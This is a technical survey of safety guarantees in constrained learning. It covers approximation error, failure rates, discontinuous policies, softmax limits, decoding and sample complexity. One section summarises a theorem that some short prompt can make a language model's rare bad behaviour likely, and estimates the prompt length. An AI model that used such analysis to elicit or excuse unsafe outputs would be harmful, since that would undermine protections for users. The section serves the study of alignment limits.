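Because ε bounds the L1 distance between the ideal policy and the nearest network at every state, it also limits how much safety the network can lose on each input, and this limit does not grow with $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the ideal policy never takes an unsafe action at some state, the nearest network takes one there with probability at most ε/2. The factor of 1/2 arises because any probability that moves to unsafe actions must come from safe ones, so the L1 distance counts it twice.

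The expected cost at any input rises by at most ε/2 times the range of possible costs. If costs lie between −10 and 5 and ε = 0.01, the rise is at most 15 × 0.005 = 0.075. A developer can allow for this by aiming for an expected cost of −0.075 at every input. If some policy achieves that, some network has an expected cost of at most zero at every input.

No such margin is available for the failure rate, because the ideal policy's rate is already zero and cannot go lower. At ε = 0.01, the network may act unsafely with probability 0.5% at each state. Over 100 steps, the probability of at least one unsafe action can reach

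$$1-0.995^{100}\approx 39\%.$$

At ε = 0.000017, which was small enough for a value gap of 0.01, the chance of failure over 100 steps is still about 0.08%, or 830 failures in a million runs. Limiting failures to one in a million runs requires an ε of about 0.00000002. The same arithmetic applies to a language model if we treat each token as an action and the prompt plus the text so far as the state. If a single wrong token is enough to make a response unsafe, a 100-token response has the same 39% limit at ε = 0.01.

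These limits apply to the network nearest the ideal policy. Training may produce different weights with a higher reward and a higher failure rate.

### Coarse policies and bell curves

Paternain and colleagues tested the effect of a coarser parametrisation in a grid world, a simulated map of square cells. An agent must cross one of two bridges to reach a goal on the other side of the map. It receives a reward of 10 at the goal and −1 for each step elsewhere. The shortest route uses an unsafe bridge, and the constraint requires the agent to avoid that bridge with 99% probability. The policy is not a neural network but a table that lists, for each cell, separate probabilities of moving up, down, left and right.

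The duality gap shrank to almost zero when the experimenters computed the exact best route for each multiplier. It shrank more slowly when they made only one approximate policy update per multiplier. They also made the policy coarser by forcing groups of cells to share the same probabilities. The gap grew as the groups became larger, and when the groups were very large, the agent could not learn a successful policy.

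The experiment confirms the direction of the effect but cannot test the size of the bound, because grouping cells makes ε so large that the bound far exceeds the range of possible rewards for any usual discount factor. If two cells share their probabilities and the ideal policy goes up in one and right in the other, the best compromise is to choose each direction half the time, which gives a distance of 1 from the ideal policy in both cells. Any grouping therefore makes ε at least 1, and a group of four cells can make it 1.5.

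The bell-curve policies common in control have a similar limitation. Paternain and colleagues concede that these policies may not be able to approximate every distribution. If the ideal policy splits its probability equally between two narrow, well-separated ranges of steering angles, a single bell curve can match only one of them, and its L1 distance from the ideal policy is about 1. With ten such ranges, the distance is about 1.8. A larger network computes the mean more accurately but does not reduce these distances.

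A class that is not universal can still contain a safe policy. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain and colleagues trained a bell-curve policy with a fixed spread to cross a square area with five obstacles, requiring a safety level of 99.9% for each obstacle. After 40,000 training iterations, the policy was safer on average than required. Their gap theorem does not cover this policy, because it requires a class that can imitate every possible policy. The task only required the policy to avoid those five obstacles.

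Policies with a finite list of actions usually end in a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities. At any one state, a softmax with suitable scores can come as close as we like to any distribution over the actions. For a language model, the difficulty is that one set of weights may not be able to produce suitable scores for every prompt.

### From lost value to constraint violation

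The gap theorem limits the loss of value, but an assessor also needs a limit on how far the network violates its constraints. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) proves such a limit for supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict known answers and its predictions do not affect which inputs come next. The task is to minimise one average loss while keeping $m$ other average losses at or below zero.

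In their setting, the ideal predictor comes from a convex set of functions, and every function in the set has a network within distance ν of it. They measure this distance as an L2 error, the square root of the average squared error over inputs. An earlier theorem, which they cite, limits the duality gap to $M\nu(1+\|\lambda\|_1)$, where $M$ limits how quickly the losses change with the predictor. Their own theorem covers any network that minimises the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier. Each of its constrained losses differs from that of the ideal solution by at most

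$$M\big[1+\kappa_1\kappa_0(1+\Delta)\big]\sqrt{\frac{2mM\nu\,(1+\|\lambda\|_1)}{\mu_0}}.$$

Here $\mu_0$ measures the curvature of the main loss, and $\kappa_0$ and $\kappa_1$ measure how sensitive the solution is because of the main loss and the constraints, respectively. Δ is the larger of the multiplier sums for the ideal problem and the network's problem. Because the ideal solution meets every constraint, this bound also limits how much the network's solution can violate them.

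The square root in the violation bound makes the requirement on the network much stricter. Suppose there is one constraint, its multiplier is 5 in both problems, and $M$, $\mu_0$, $\kappa_0$ and $\kappa_1$ all equal 1. The duality gap is then at most $6\nu$, and the violation is at most $7\sqrt{12\nu}$. With $\nu = 0.00167$, the gap is at most 0.01, but the bound allows a violation of up to 0.99. To lower the violation bound to 0.01 as well, $\nu$ must be about 0.00000017, roughly 10,000 times smaller.

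The square root arises because the dual function is flat near its maximum, so a multiplier with a nearly optimal dual value can still be some distance from the optimal multiplier. That distance can grow with the square root of the error in the dual value. For the ideal problem, the slope of the dual function equals the constrained loss, so an error in the multiplier produces a proportional error in the constraint.

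The argument requires the main loss to be strongly convex, so that each multiplier has exactly one best ideal predictor. This rules out ties like the one between the cautious and fast cars, which had equal Lagrangian scores although only one was safe. In reinforcement learning, a controller's total reward is linear in its occupation measure and lacks this curvature, so the theorem does not carry over directly. The theorem also assumes that some predictor satisfies the constraints with a margin, and that near the solution each constraint responds differently to changes in the predictor.

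Elenter and colleagues tested how a network's expressiveness affects its constraint violations on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Their constraints required a small network's predictions to change little when they altered the defendant's recorded gender or race. The network violated at least one constraint in 85% of the training iterations they show, so stopping at an arbitrary iteration would usually give a network that breaks a constraint. However, the final network's violations were always close to those of a network drawn at random from the training sequence. They also made the model less expressive by compressing its inputs to fewer dimensions, and the largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten as they relaxed this compression.

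Both the theorem and the experiment concern average constraints. An L2 error can also be small despite large errors on rare inputs. If we weight inputs by how often they occur, ν = 0.01 allows an error of 1 on one input in 10,000. The ε of Paternain and colleagues does not allow this, because it applies to the worst state.

### Rich classes and their convex hulls

The duality gap of a network class is small when the class approximates its convex hull well, even if it cannot approximate every function. The convex hull contains every function formed by a weighted average of its members' outputs. Elenter and colleagues note that this hull, together with its limit points, is the smallest set of ideal functions that their argument can use. Boero and colleagues apply the same idea to constraints that must hold on almost every input, and their guarantee includes an approximation term for the richness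 of the class.

Wider networks help because they can compute averages of narrower ones. If one network predicts 2 at some input and another predicts 4, a network twice as wide can run both side by side and output 3. It can do this at every input, so the class of wider networks contains the average of any two narrower networks.

A class of predictors can be close to its convex hull and still contain no safe predictor. The straight-line predictors $f(x)=ax+b$ are an example. The average of two lines is a line, so this class equals its own convex hull and its distance from the hull is zero. Suppose the constraint requires predictions within 0.1 of $x^2$ at the inputs −1, 0 and 1, where the correct answers are 1, 0 and 1. The best line is constant at 0.5 and has an error of 0.5 at all three inputs, so no line meets the constraint. An assessor who reads that a duality gap is small because the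 class is close to its convex hull should therefore also ask for evidence that the class contains a safe policy.

The guarantee for the network that training returns is weaker still. Boero and colleagues prove that at least one of the networks that minimise the Lagrangian on the training data nearly meets the constraints, but training may return another minimiser that does not. Their bound also has an extra term for the error in complementary slackness, the condition that an input's multiplier is zero whenever the constraint holds with a margin at that input.

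Developers can also direct a network's limited capacity to the inputs where errors matter most. *Sufficiently Accurate Model Learning for Planning* (Zhang, Paternain and Ribeiro, 2021) does this for networks that predict how a physical system will move. For a small drone that has to land precisely, it constrains the average prediction error close to the ground, where the drone's own airflow disturbs it. The paper also bounds the gap between the ideal problem and the one developers solve in practice, and this gap shrinks with a more expressive network and more data.

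### Measuring the approximation error

It is unclear whether anyone has measured ε for a neural network policy. Neither paper by Paternain and colleagues gives a measured value, and Elenter and colleagues say that finding ν exactly is generally not straightforward.

ε is hard to measure because its definition covers every policy and every state. A developer could train a network to imitate one target policy and record the distance at a sample of states. A small distance would show that the network can imitate that target at those states, but the distance could be much larger for another target or at another state. A structural argument can, however, prove that ε is large, as with the shared cells and the bell curves.

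To assess safety, it is often enough to compare the deployed network with a single reference policy known to be safe. If the L1 distance between them at some input is 0.002, the network's failure rate there is at most 0.1 percentage points above the reference policy's. If there are only a few possible actions, we can calculate this distance exactly from the two policies' action probabilities. Because the comparison uses the trained weights, it includes the optimiser's errors, which ε does not, but it covers only the inputs at which we compare the two policies.

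## When no network of the chosen kind can be safe on every input

The L1 distance between action probabilities is of little use for a controller that gives one command in each state. If the ideal policy steers at 0.10 radians and the network at 0.11, they never choose the same action, so their distance is 2, the maximum. The gap between the commands themselves is a more sensible measure for such controllers, and universal approximation theorems bound that gap.

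### What universal approximation theorems promise

The best-known theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer, which compute

$$g(x)=C\,\sigma(Ax+b).$$

The matrices $A$ and $C$ and the vector $b$ hold the weights, and $\sigma$ is a fixed function that acts on each hidden unit separately. Suppose that $\sigma$ is continuous but not a polynomial, that $K$ is a compact (closed and bounded) set of inputs, and that the target $f$ is continuous on $K$. Then for any $\eta>0$ there are a number of hidden units and a choice of weights for which

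$$\sup_{x\in K}\|f(x)-g(x)\|\le\eta.$$

This bound holds at every input in $K$, as a per-input constraint requires. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019) traces results of this kind to George Cybenko in 1989 and Kurt Hornik in 1991. *Transformers Are Universally Consistent* (2025) credits Hanin and Sellke with another version, in which each layer needs only one more unit than the input has dimensions, but the number of layers can grow without limit.

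The theorem establishes that a suitable network exists, but not how many units it needs or how to find its weights. It also places no limit on the error outside $K$. For example, suppose $K$ covers speeds up to 40 m/s. The output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so as the speed rises past 40 m/s, the output eventually follows a straight line, whatever the safe command is.

Language models use transformers, whose attention layers combine information from different tokens. Yun and colleagues prove a similar theorem for transformers. The input is a matrix with $d$ numbers for each of $n$ tokens, and the target is any continuous function from a compact set of such matrices to matrices of the same size. If the numbers that encode each token's position are trainable, some transformer comes within any chosen distance of the target. Each of its blocks needs only two attention heads of size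 1 and a hidden layer of four units.

However, the distance in this theorem is an average over the domain:

$$d_p(f,g)=\Big(\int\|f(X)-g(X)\|_p^p\,dX\Big)^{1/p},\qquad 1\le p<\infty.$$

Like the L2 error in the theorem of Elenter and colleagues, it can be small even when errors are large on a small part of the domain. The theorem guarantees even less for real prompts, because a fixed vocabulary yields only finitely many prompts of a given length. Finitely many points have no volume, so the theorem alone does not rule out a large error at every one of them.

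The proof also suggests how large a universal network may have to be. One stage lays a grid with spacing $\delta$ over the inputs and uses $\delta^{-d}+1$ attention layers. With $\delta=0.1$ and $d=10$ numbers per token, that is about ten billion layers. A particular target may need far fewer, but universality is not evidence that a given model is large enough.

### Leaving room for error

Even if the network's error is bounded at every input, an ideal policy exactly at the threshold leaves no room for that error, so the network should imitate a target somewhat below the threshold.

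If the cost changes by at most $L$ per unit of action, the required margin follows from

$$c(x,g(x))\le c(x,f(x))+L\,\|g(x)-f(x)\|\le c(x,f(x))+L\eta.$$

With $L=2$ and a uniform error of $\eta=0.05$, the network's cost is at most 0.1 above the target's. So if the target's cost is at most −0.1 at every input in $K$, some network is safe on all of $K$. If the cost is how many metres the car's outermost wheel is past the edge line, the target has to keep that wheel at least 10 centimetres inside the line.

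At some inputs only one output is safe, so the network has no margin for error. In the emergency-braking example, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs its maximum deceleration of 5 m/s² to stop within 40 metres. If the obstacle is 41 metres away, the car must brake at 4.88 m/s² or more, so the network can fall short of full braking by 0.12 m/s². At 40.1 metres it can fall short by about 0.01 m/s², and at 40 metres it cannot fall short at all. No positive $\eta$ works for all these states unless the output layer clips the command so that the network can brake at exactly the maximum. Without such a layer, the developer has to exclude the states closest to the stopping limit from the safety claim. A network that always brakes within 0.05 m/s² of the maximum stops within about 40.4 metres, so at this speed the claim can cover obstacles at least that far away.

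### Passing an obstacle on the left or the right

The theorem also needs a continuous target, and for some tasks no safe policy is continuous. In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) study a vehicle that must pass an obstacle in the middle of the road. The best route goes around it on the side where the vehicle starts. An ordinary network's steering angle varies continuously with the vehicle's position, so from some starting position between left and right, the network steers the vehicle between the two routes and into the obstacle.

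A simplified version of the argument needs only the intermediate value theorem. Suppose the forward speed is constant, and let $F(s)$ be the vehicle's sideways position when it reaches the obstacle, if it starts at sideways position $s$. If the policy and the physics are both Lipschitz continuous (their outputs change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in their inputs), then $F$ is continuous. If $F(a)$ is to the left of the obstacle and $F(b)$ is to the right, some starting position between $a$ and $b$ leads to a collision. So do starting positions very close to it. If the input distribution covers that stretch of road, collisions have positive probability, so the policy is not even safe on almost every input.

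Zou and colleagues extend this to general state spaces by following loops of states through time. They call a set contractible if every loop in it can shrink to a point without crossing the unsafe region. If a continuous policy keeps every trajectory safe and brings it into a contractible goal region by time $T$, the system's motion carries any loop of states into that region, where the loop can shrink to a point. The set of all state-time pairs the system reaches must therefore be contractible. Two theorems follow from this.

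In the first, some of the best routes pass the obstacle on one side and some on the other. A loop that goes out along a route on one side and back along a route on the other surrounds the obstacle and cannot shrink to a point without crossing it, so no continuous policy can follow both routes. A continuous policy can still be safe if it passes the obstacle on the same side from every start, but it earns less reward.

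In the second case, the starting states surround the obstacle, and no continuous policy can both stay safe and reach the goal from all of them. For example, suppose a ring of vehicles surrounds a pillar and all of them head for a parking area off to one side. Under a continuous policy, their positions form a closed curve at every moment, and that curve cannot move off the pillar without some vehicle hitting it. The theorem depends on the requirement to reach the goal, since a vehicle that never moves is safe from every start outside the pillar.

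Making the network larger or steeper narrows the band of dangerous starts but never removes it, and tests on random starts can easily miss a narrow band. Zou and colleagues compared their method with two standard algorithms that learn continuous policies, using one simulated task with a stationary obstacle and another with a second vehicle approaching from the left. On random starts, the better of the two algorithms, DSAC, earned about as much reward as their method and seemed to satisfy the constraints. But when they plotted the first command against the starting position, both continuous policies steered straight ahead near the centre of the road. In the stationary-obstacle task, they also started the vehicle at the centre and one centimetre to either side, and the continuous policy violated the constraint.

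They attribute the good results on random starts to the tiny share of starts that are dangerous. If the dangerous band is one centimetre wide and the starts are spread evenly over four metres, there is a 78% chance that a hundred random test drives all miss it. A physical robot driving at 0.3 m/s towards a square obstacle failed in the same way. Under the continuous policy, it got past the obstacle from starts at the sides but hit it from a central start.

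### A policy that can jump

Zou and colleagues address this with an algorithm called multimodal policy optimisation (MUPO). Its network outputs several weighted bell curves over actions, and the controller takes the action at the centre of the curve with the highest weight. The centres and weights vary continuously with the state, but the command jumps when one weight overtakes another. MUPO also limits how steeply the network's outputs can change, so that the jump comes from switching between curves and not from a very steep change in one curve's centre. In simulations, the policy could turn left from one start and right from another a centimetre away, and the robot avoided the obstacle from every starting position tested.

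Switching also makes the universal approximation theorem usable again. Suppose a continuous "pass left" policy is safe with a margin from every start up to half a metre right of centre, and a continuous "pass right" policy is safe with a margin from every start up to half a metre left of centre. A separate network can approximate each policy, and the switch can fall anywhere in the one-metre range of starts where both policies are safe.

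MUPO does not prove that training finds such a policy. It subtracts a penalty for safety violations from the reward, which limits violations only as far as the optimiser succeeds. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of bell curves cannot approximate every distribution. More flexible models exist, but finding their most probable action takes a lot of computation.

*Discontinuity-Sensitive Optimal Control Learning by Mixture of Experts* (2018), an earlier paper on drones, shows that switching between networks is not enough on its own. Its networks predict a quadcopter's whole trajectory from its starting state. As the start moves vertically, the best route changes from passing above a spherical obstacle to passing below it. For starts near this change, a single network predicted a path through the obstacle. A mixture of several networks, each covering some of the starting states,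 predicted paths on the correct side and violated the constraint much less, but the paths still grazed the obstacle. The paper recommends either adding a margin to the modelled obstacle or using a separate mechanism to avoid collisions.

The topological theorems apply to policies that give one command per state. A policy that chooses at random can avoid the jump, because its probability of passing on the left can fall gradually from 1 to 0 while each drive still keeps to one side. However, the policy must not repeat the random choice at every step, and a single bell curve over commands cannot represent a choice between left and right.

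### Why a softmax never reaches zero

Prompts are discrete, so a language model can respond quite differently to two similar prompts without there being any prompt in between. What stops it from being perfectly safe is the way it produces probabilities. At each step the network gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

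Finite weights produce finite scores, and the exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token has a positive probability. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. If a prompt has at least one unsafe response, the failure rate on that prompt under plain sampling is above zero for every choice of weights.

Training can push the rate of unsafe outputs towards zero but not all the way. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one of them unsafe. To lower the unsafe token's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million, the gap between the two tokens' scores must grow from 6.9 to 13.8, and each further thousandfold reduction adds another 6.9. A probability of exactly zero would need an infinite gap. None of these networks can therefore give unsafe outputs probability zero, although some may be able to keep that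 probability to one in a billion or less.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) make this point about safety training in general in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They call training support-preserving if every response that had a positive probability before training still has one afterwards. Such training makes harmful responses rarer but never reduces their probability to zero. They add that this doesn't make alignment impossible or existing systems inevitably unsafe.

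A positive probability can also be far too small to matter. If all scores lie between −15 and 15 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each token has a probability of at least $e^{-30}/50{,}000$, or about $2\times10^{-18}$. The lower limit for any particular 100-token response is then about $10^{-1773}$. The positive-probability argument applies equally to such a number and to a failure rate of 10%, so it rules out a claim of exactly zero but gives an assessor no information about the actual rate. The argument can even fail in practice, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds the exponential to exactly zero for a token whose score is more than about 104 below the highest.

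### What truncated decoding changes

Developers often don't sample from the full softmax. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-$k$ sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose total probability reaches a set level. The last two rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. All three give the discarded tokens a probability of exactly zero, so the failure rate on a prompt can also be zero. The deployed policy is then the network together with its decoding rule, and anyone claiming that it is safe has to specify both.

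Truncation can lower or raise the failure rate, depending on where the unsafe token ranks. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04. Nucleus sampling at a level of 0.95 keeps the first three, which total 0.96. If only the fourth token leads to an unsafe response, the failure rate falls from 4% to zero. If only the third does, the rate rises from 6% to 6.25%.

Greedy decoding is the extreme case, because each prompt has only one response and its failure rate is either 0% or 100%. If one of two tokens leads to an unsafe response, raising that token's probability from 49% to 51% raises the failure rate from 0% to 100%. An assessor can check a greedy policy on one prompt by generating one response, if the software reproduces it exactly. Truncated sampling is much harder to check exhaustively, because with two surviving tokens at each step, a prompt has about $10^{30}$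 possible responses of 100 tokens.

### Can some prompt always bring out a rare behaviour?

A low failure rate on one prompt does not limit the rate on another. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, some prompt makes a rare bad behaviour likely. Its framework, called behaviour expectation bounds, scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and measures a model by the expected score of its next sentence.

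The theorem assumes that the model's distribution $P$ over whole texts is a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+,\qquad \alpha>0.$$

The bad component must have an expected score of at most some $\gamma<0$ after every possible prompt. The two components must also remain distinguishable. However many sentences one draws from $P_-$, the expected KL divergence between the components' distributions for the next sentence has to stay above a fixed $\beta>0$. Then for any $\epsilon>0$ there is a prompt after which the model's expected score is below $\gamma+\epsilon$, with a length in sentences of

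$$\frac1\beta\Big(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\epsilon+\log4\Big).$$

The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which component produced the text. By Bayes' rule, a prompt $s$ multiplies the odds of the bad component by $P_-(s)/P_+(s)$. For text drawn from $P_-$, the logarithm of this factor grows by more than $\beta$ per sentence on average. If $\alpha=e^{-20}$ (about one in 500 million), $\beta=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives 4.7 sentences. Five sentences that each multiply the odds of the bad component by $e^5$ raise them to about 150 to 1. If safety training makes $\alpha$ a million times smaller, the formula gives only 7.5 sentences.

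According to Wolf and colleagues, truncated decoding does not prevent this, because the whole distribution converges to the bad component. Generating $n$ responses and keeping the best-scoring one adds only $(\log n)/\beta$ to the length, so with $\beta=5$, choosing among 1,000 responses adds 1.4 sentences.

The paper's abstract describes the result as applying to any behaviour with a positive probability, but the theorem also requires the mixture assumption. This assumption fails for a model that ignores its prompt and makes each sentence bad with probability 0.01, independently of the others. Bad behaviour is always possible for this model, but no prompt makes it more likely. A component that produced only bad sentences would produce $n$ of them in a row with probability 1, while the model does so with probability $0.01^n$. The component's weight could then be at most $0.01^n$ for every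 $n$, so it must be zero.

For a model with a limited context window, a mixture of this kind can exist, but its always-bad component may have too little weight for the theorem to matter. Suppose the window in this example holds 100 sentences and the always-bad component has a weight of $10^{-200}$. Each bad sentence in the prompt makes that component about 100 times more likely, so after 99 of them its weight is still only 1%. The softmax argument therefore doesn't establish the theorem's assumption. The theorem matters for such a model only if $\alpha$ is large enough, relative to $\beta$, for the prompt to fit in the window.

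It is also a strong requirement that the bad component stay bad after every prompt. The requirement fails if the component can return to good behaviour partway through a text, as a story may switch from one speaker to another. Wolf and colleagues defend the mixture by noting that training text comes from many sources, some of which behave badly, and that models seem to infer from a prompt which kind of source to continue. For the Llama family of open models, they estimate $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20. They could not extract the true components, so they based these estimates on models they trained to show the bad behaviour.

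If the estimates are right, the prompts are short. Even with the values least favourable to an attacker, $\log(1/\alpha)=30$ and $\beta=5$, the formula gives 6.7 sentences at $\epsilon=0.1$. This is an upper bound, so a shorter prompt might have the same effect. Wolf and colleagues mention that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a model, but a limit this tight would also exclude many ordinary requests.

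## From inputs seen in training to inputs not seen

Suppose the network class contains a safe policy, and training produces weights that meet the constraint on every training input. The network may still be unsafe on other inputs. For example, it could memorise the training prompts, answer each of them safely, and give a dangerous answer to every other prompt.

Passing on a sample is much stronger evidence if someone fixed the policy before drawing the sample. A policy that is unsafe on 1% of inputs has a probability of $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, of being safe on 1,000 random inputs. But the optimiser picks the weights using those same inputs, so we have to ask whether any unsafe network in the class could pass by luck. If the class contains $M$ networks, the probability that one of those that are unsafe on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs passes on all $N$ samples is at most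 $M(1-\varepsilon)^N$. This is below $\delta$ when

$$N\ge\frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For networks with a million 16-bit weights, $\ln M\approx 11$ million, so $\varepsilon=1\%$ would require about 1.1 billion inputs. Counting networks is crude, and sharper measures of a class's richness can reduce the number of inputs required. These measures are used to establish uniform convergence, which means that with enough samples, the sample average is close to the true average for every network in the class at once.

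### What it means to learn a per-input constraint

Boero and colleagues define a notion of learnability for constraints that must hold on almost every input. Let $\ell_0$ be the loss to minimise and $\ell$ the constrained loss, with threshold zero. Let $P^\star$ be the lowest average of $\ell_0$ that any predictor in the class can achieve while meeting the constraint on almost every input. The class is "probably approximately correct constrained" (PACC) learnable if, for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, some learning rule with enough samples returns a predictor $f$ that satisfies both of these conditions with probability at least $1-\delta$:

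$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\ell_0(f)]-P^\star\big|\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Pr[\ell(f)\le0]\ge1-\varepsilon.$$

The required number of samples may depend on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ but not on the distribution of the data.

The second condition requires safety on at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of inputs, whereas the original problem requires it on almost every input. More data can make $\varepsilon$ smaller but never zero. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) uses an earlier definition for average constraints, which requires the average constrained loss to be at most $\varepsilon$ above its limit. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the earlier definition allows the average loss to exceed its limit by up to 0.01, while the second condition allows violations of any size on 1% of inputs.

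With per-input constraints, a finite sample can fail to rule out unsafe predictors but, with probability one, does not rule out a safe one. If the constraints are on averages, sampling can rule out the best predictor. Chamon and colleagues give an example with two candidates, in which the better one meets two average constraints exactly. A positive sampling error makes it appear to violate one constraint, and a negative error makes it appear to violate the other. Training on the sample therefore almost surely selects the other candidate, whose loss is 1/8, compared with 1/16 for the better one.

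Enforcing a per-input constraint only on a sample allows predictors that violate it on other inputs, so the trained predictor's true loss can be lower than $P^\star$. The first condition also prevents it from falling far below $P^\star$. A true loss below $P^\star$ means that the predictor violates the constraint with positive probability.

### A one-dimensional example

Uniform convergence is enough for ordinary learning, but Boero and colleagues show with a simple problem that it is not enough here:

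$$\min_\theta\ (\theta-1)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\le x\ \text{ for almost every } x\in[0,1].$$

If $x$ can come arbitrarily close to zero, the constraint forces $\theta\le0$. The best choice is $\theta=0$, and the optimal value is 1. A learner that sees only $N$ samples will set $\theta$ to the smallest of them, $x_1$, and obtain the value $(1-x_1)^2$. The gap between the two values is $2x_1-x_1^2$. If $F$ is the distribution function of $x$, then with probability $1-\delta$

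$$F(x_1)\le1-\delta^{1/N}.$$

The learned $\theta$ violates the constraint at every $x$ below $x_1$, a fraction $F(x_1)$ of inputs. The violation is largest near $x=0$, where it approaches $x_1$.

The table compares a uniform distribution with $F(x)=e^{1-1/x}$, under which small inputs are very rare. The probability that $x$ is below 0.1 is 10% under the uniform distribution and about 0.012% under $F$. All figures in the table are upper limits at 95% confidence.

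| Distribution | Samples | Share of inputs violated | Largest violation | Gap in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| uniform | 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| $e^{1-1/x}$ | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| $e^{1-1/x}$ | 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.11 | 0.21 |

The share of violated inputs is the same for both distributions and falls in proportion to $1/N$. At 1,000 samples, the largest violation is about 50 times greater under the second distribution, a difference an assessor would miss by measuring only the share of violated inputs. Ten times as much data barely reduces this violation, and lowering the gap to 0.006 under the second distribution would take about $10^{145}$ samples. Other distributions need even more, so no sample size works for all of them and the problem is not PACC learnable.

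### Why a large multiplier marks a rare but important input

Boero and colleagues write the optimal multiplier at each input as a ratio,

$$\lambda^\star(x)=\frac{P^\star_\lambda(x)}{D(x)}.$$

The numerator measures how sensitive the optimal value is to relaxing the constraint at $x$, and the denominator is the probability (or density) of $x$. A multiplier is therefore large when the constraint at $x$ strongly affects the optimal value but $x$ rarely appears in the data.

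Suppose the example has only two inputs, $x=0$ with probability $p$ and $x=1$ otherwise. Relaxing the constraint at $x=0$ by 0.01 lowers the optimal value from 1 to $0.99^2$, or by about 0.02, so the sensitivity is 2 and the multiplier is $2/p$, which is 4 when $p=0.5$ and 2,000 when $p=0.001$. When $p=0.001$, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 samples has $x=0$. The learner then chooses $\theta=1$ and violates the constraint by 1 whenever $x=0$ occurs. In the continuous example, all the sensitivity is at the single point $x=0$, which has probability zero, so the multiplier is unbounded.

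If no optimal multiplier exceeds $\gamma$, the optimal dual value on the sample differs from the true one by at most

$$2\zeta_0+\gamma\zeta$$

with probability at least $1-3\delta$, where $\zeta_0$ and $\zeta$ are the uniform-convergence errors of the objective and the constraint. For a constrained loss with a range of 1, $N=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, $\zeta$ is at least 0.043, even before we add the term for the richness of the class. The constraint's contribution to the bound is then at least 0.17 for $\gamma=4$ and 86 for $\gamma=2{,}000$, which is vacuous. When $\zeta$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, a multiplier ten times larger requires a hundred times more data for the same bound.

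Developers can use large multipliers to decide which kinds of input to collect more of. However, training assigns multipliers only to inputs in the sample, so the multipliers can't reveal a dangerous input outside it.

### What clipping gains and what it gives up

A developer can also cap every multiplier at a chosen $\gamma$, which is called clipping. Boero and colleagues prove that the clipped problem is the dual of a relaxed problem, in which the constraint at input $x$ becomes $\ell(f,x)\le u(x)$ and the objective includes a penalty of $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[|u(x)|]$. The optimiser can then violate any constraint for a penalty of $\gamma$ per unit, and a penalty of this form tends to concentrate the violations on a few inputs.

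In the two-input example with $p=0.001$, the relaxed problem is to minimise $(\theta-1)^2+\gamma p\,\theta$ for $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and its solution is $\theta=1-\gamma p/2$. A cap of $\gamma=2{,}000$ still gives $\theta=0$, but a cap of $\gamma=200$ gives $\theta=0.9$. With the lower cap, the optimal value is 0.19, and a sample that misses $x=0$ gives a value of 0. This error of 0.19, compared with 1 without clipping, makes the relaxed problem easier to learn. But its solution violates the original constraint by 0.9 at $x=0$, even with unlimited data. The theorem for clipping bounds only the dual value, not the share of inputs that violate the original constraint.

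Relaxing a constraint can help when the training point is misleading. Boero and colleagues fit a polynomial to noisy measurements of a sine wave, requiring the curve to pass within a set distance of every measurement. Capping the multipliers at 1.3 relaxed this constraint at a small fraction of points and produced a smoother curve that generalised better. For a safety constraint, the developer has to check whether the relaxed inputs are labelling errors or real dangers, because both can have large multipliers.

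Hounie and colleagues use a quadratic penalty, $\beta\,\mathbb{E}[u(x)^2]$, so doubling a violation quadruples the penalty. They also tested models trained under unrelaxed per-input constraints on held-out inputs, and compared them with models trained under average constraints. In a task about refusing harmful requests, the average constrained loss over the worst 5% of inputs was 0.09 with per-input constraints and 0.31 with average constraints. The corresponding losses were 9.4 and 18 in choosing when to call software tools, and 2.4 and 120 in ranking search passages. They measured these losses on particular test sets and left finite-sample bounds to future work.

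### Allowing a stated share of failures

A chance constraint sets the permitted probability of violation in advance. In the one-dimensional example, we could require $\theta\le x$ on only 99% of inputs. Under $F(x)=e^{1-1/x}$, the best choice is $\theta\approx0.178$, and its value is 0.675. A learner with 1,000 samples can set $\theta$ to the tenth smallest, and at 95% confidence the value is within about 0.035 of the optimum. With 10,000 samples and the hundredth smallest, the value is within about 0.01 of the optimum. Learning is much faster than before because the rarest inputs no longer determine the best $\theta$.

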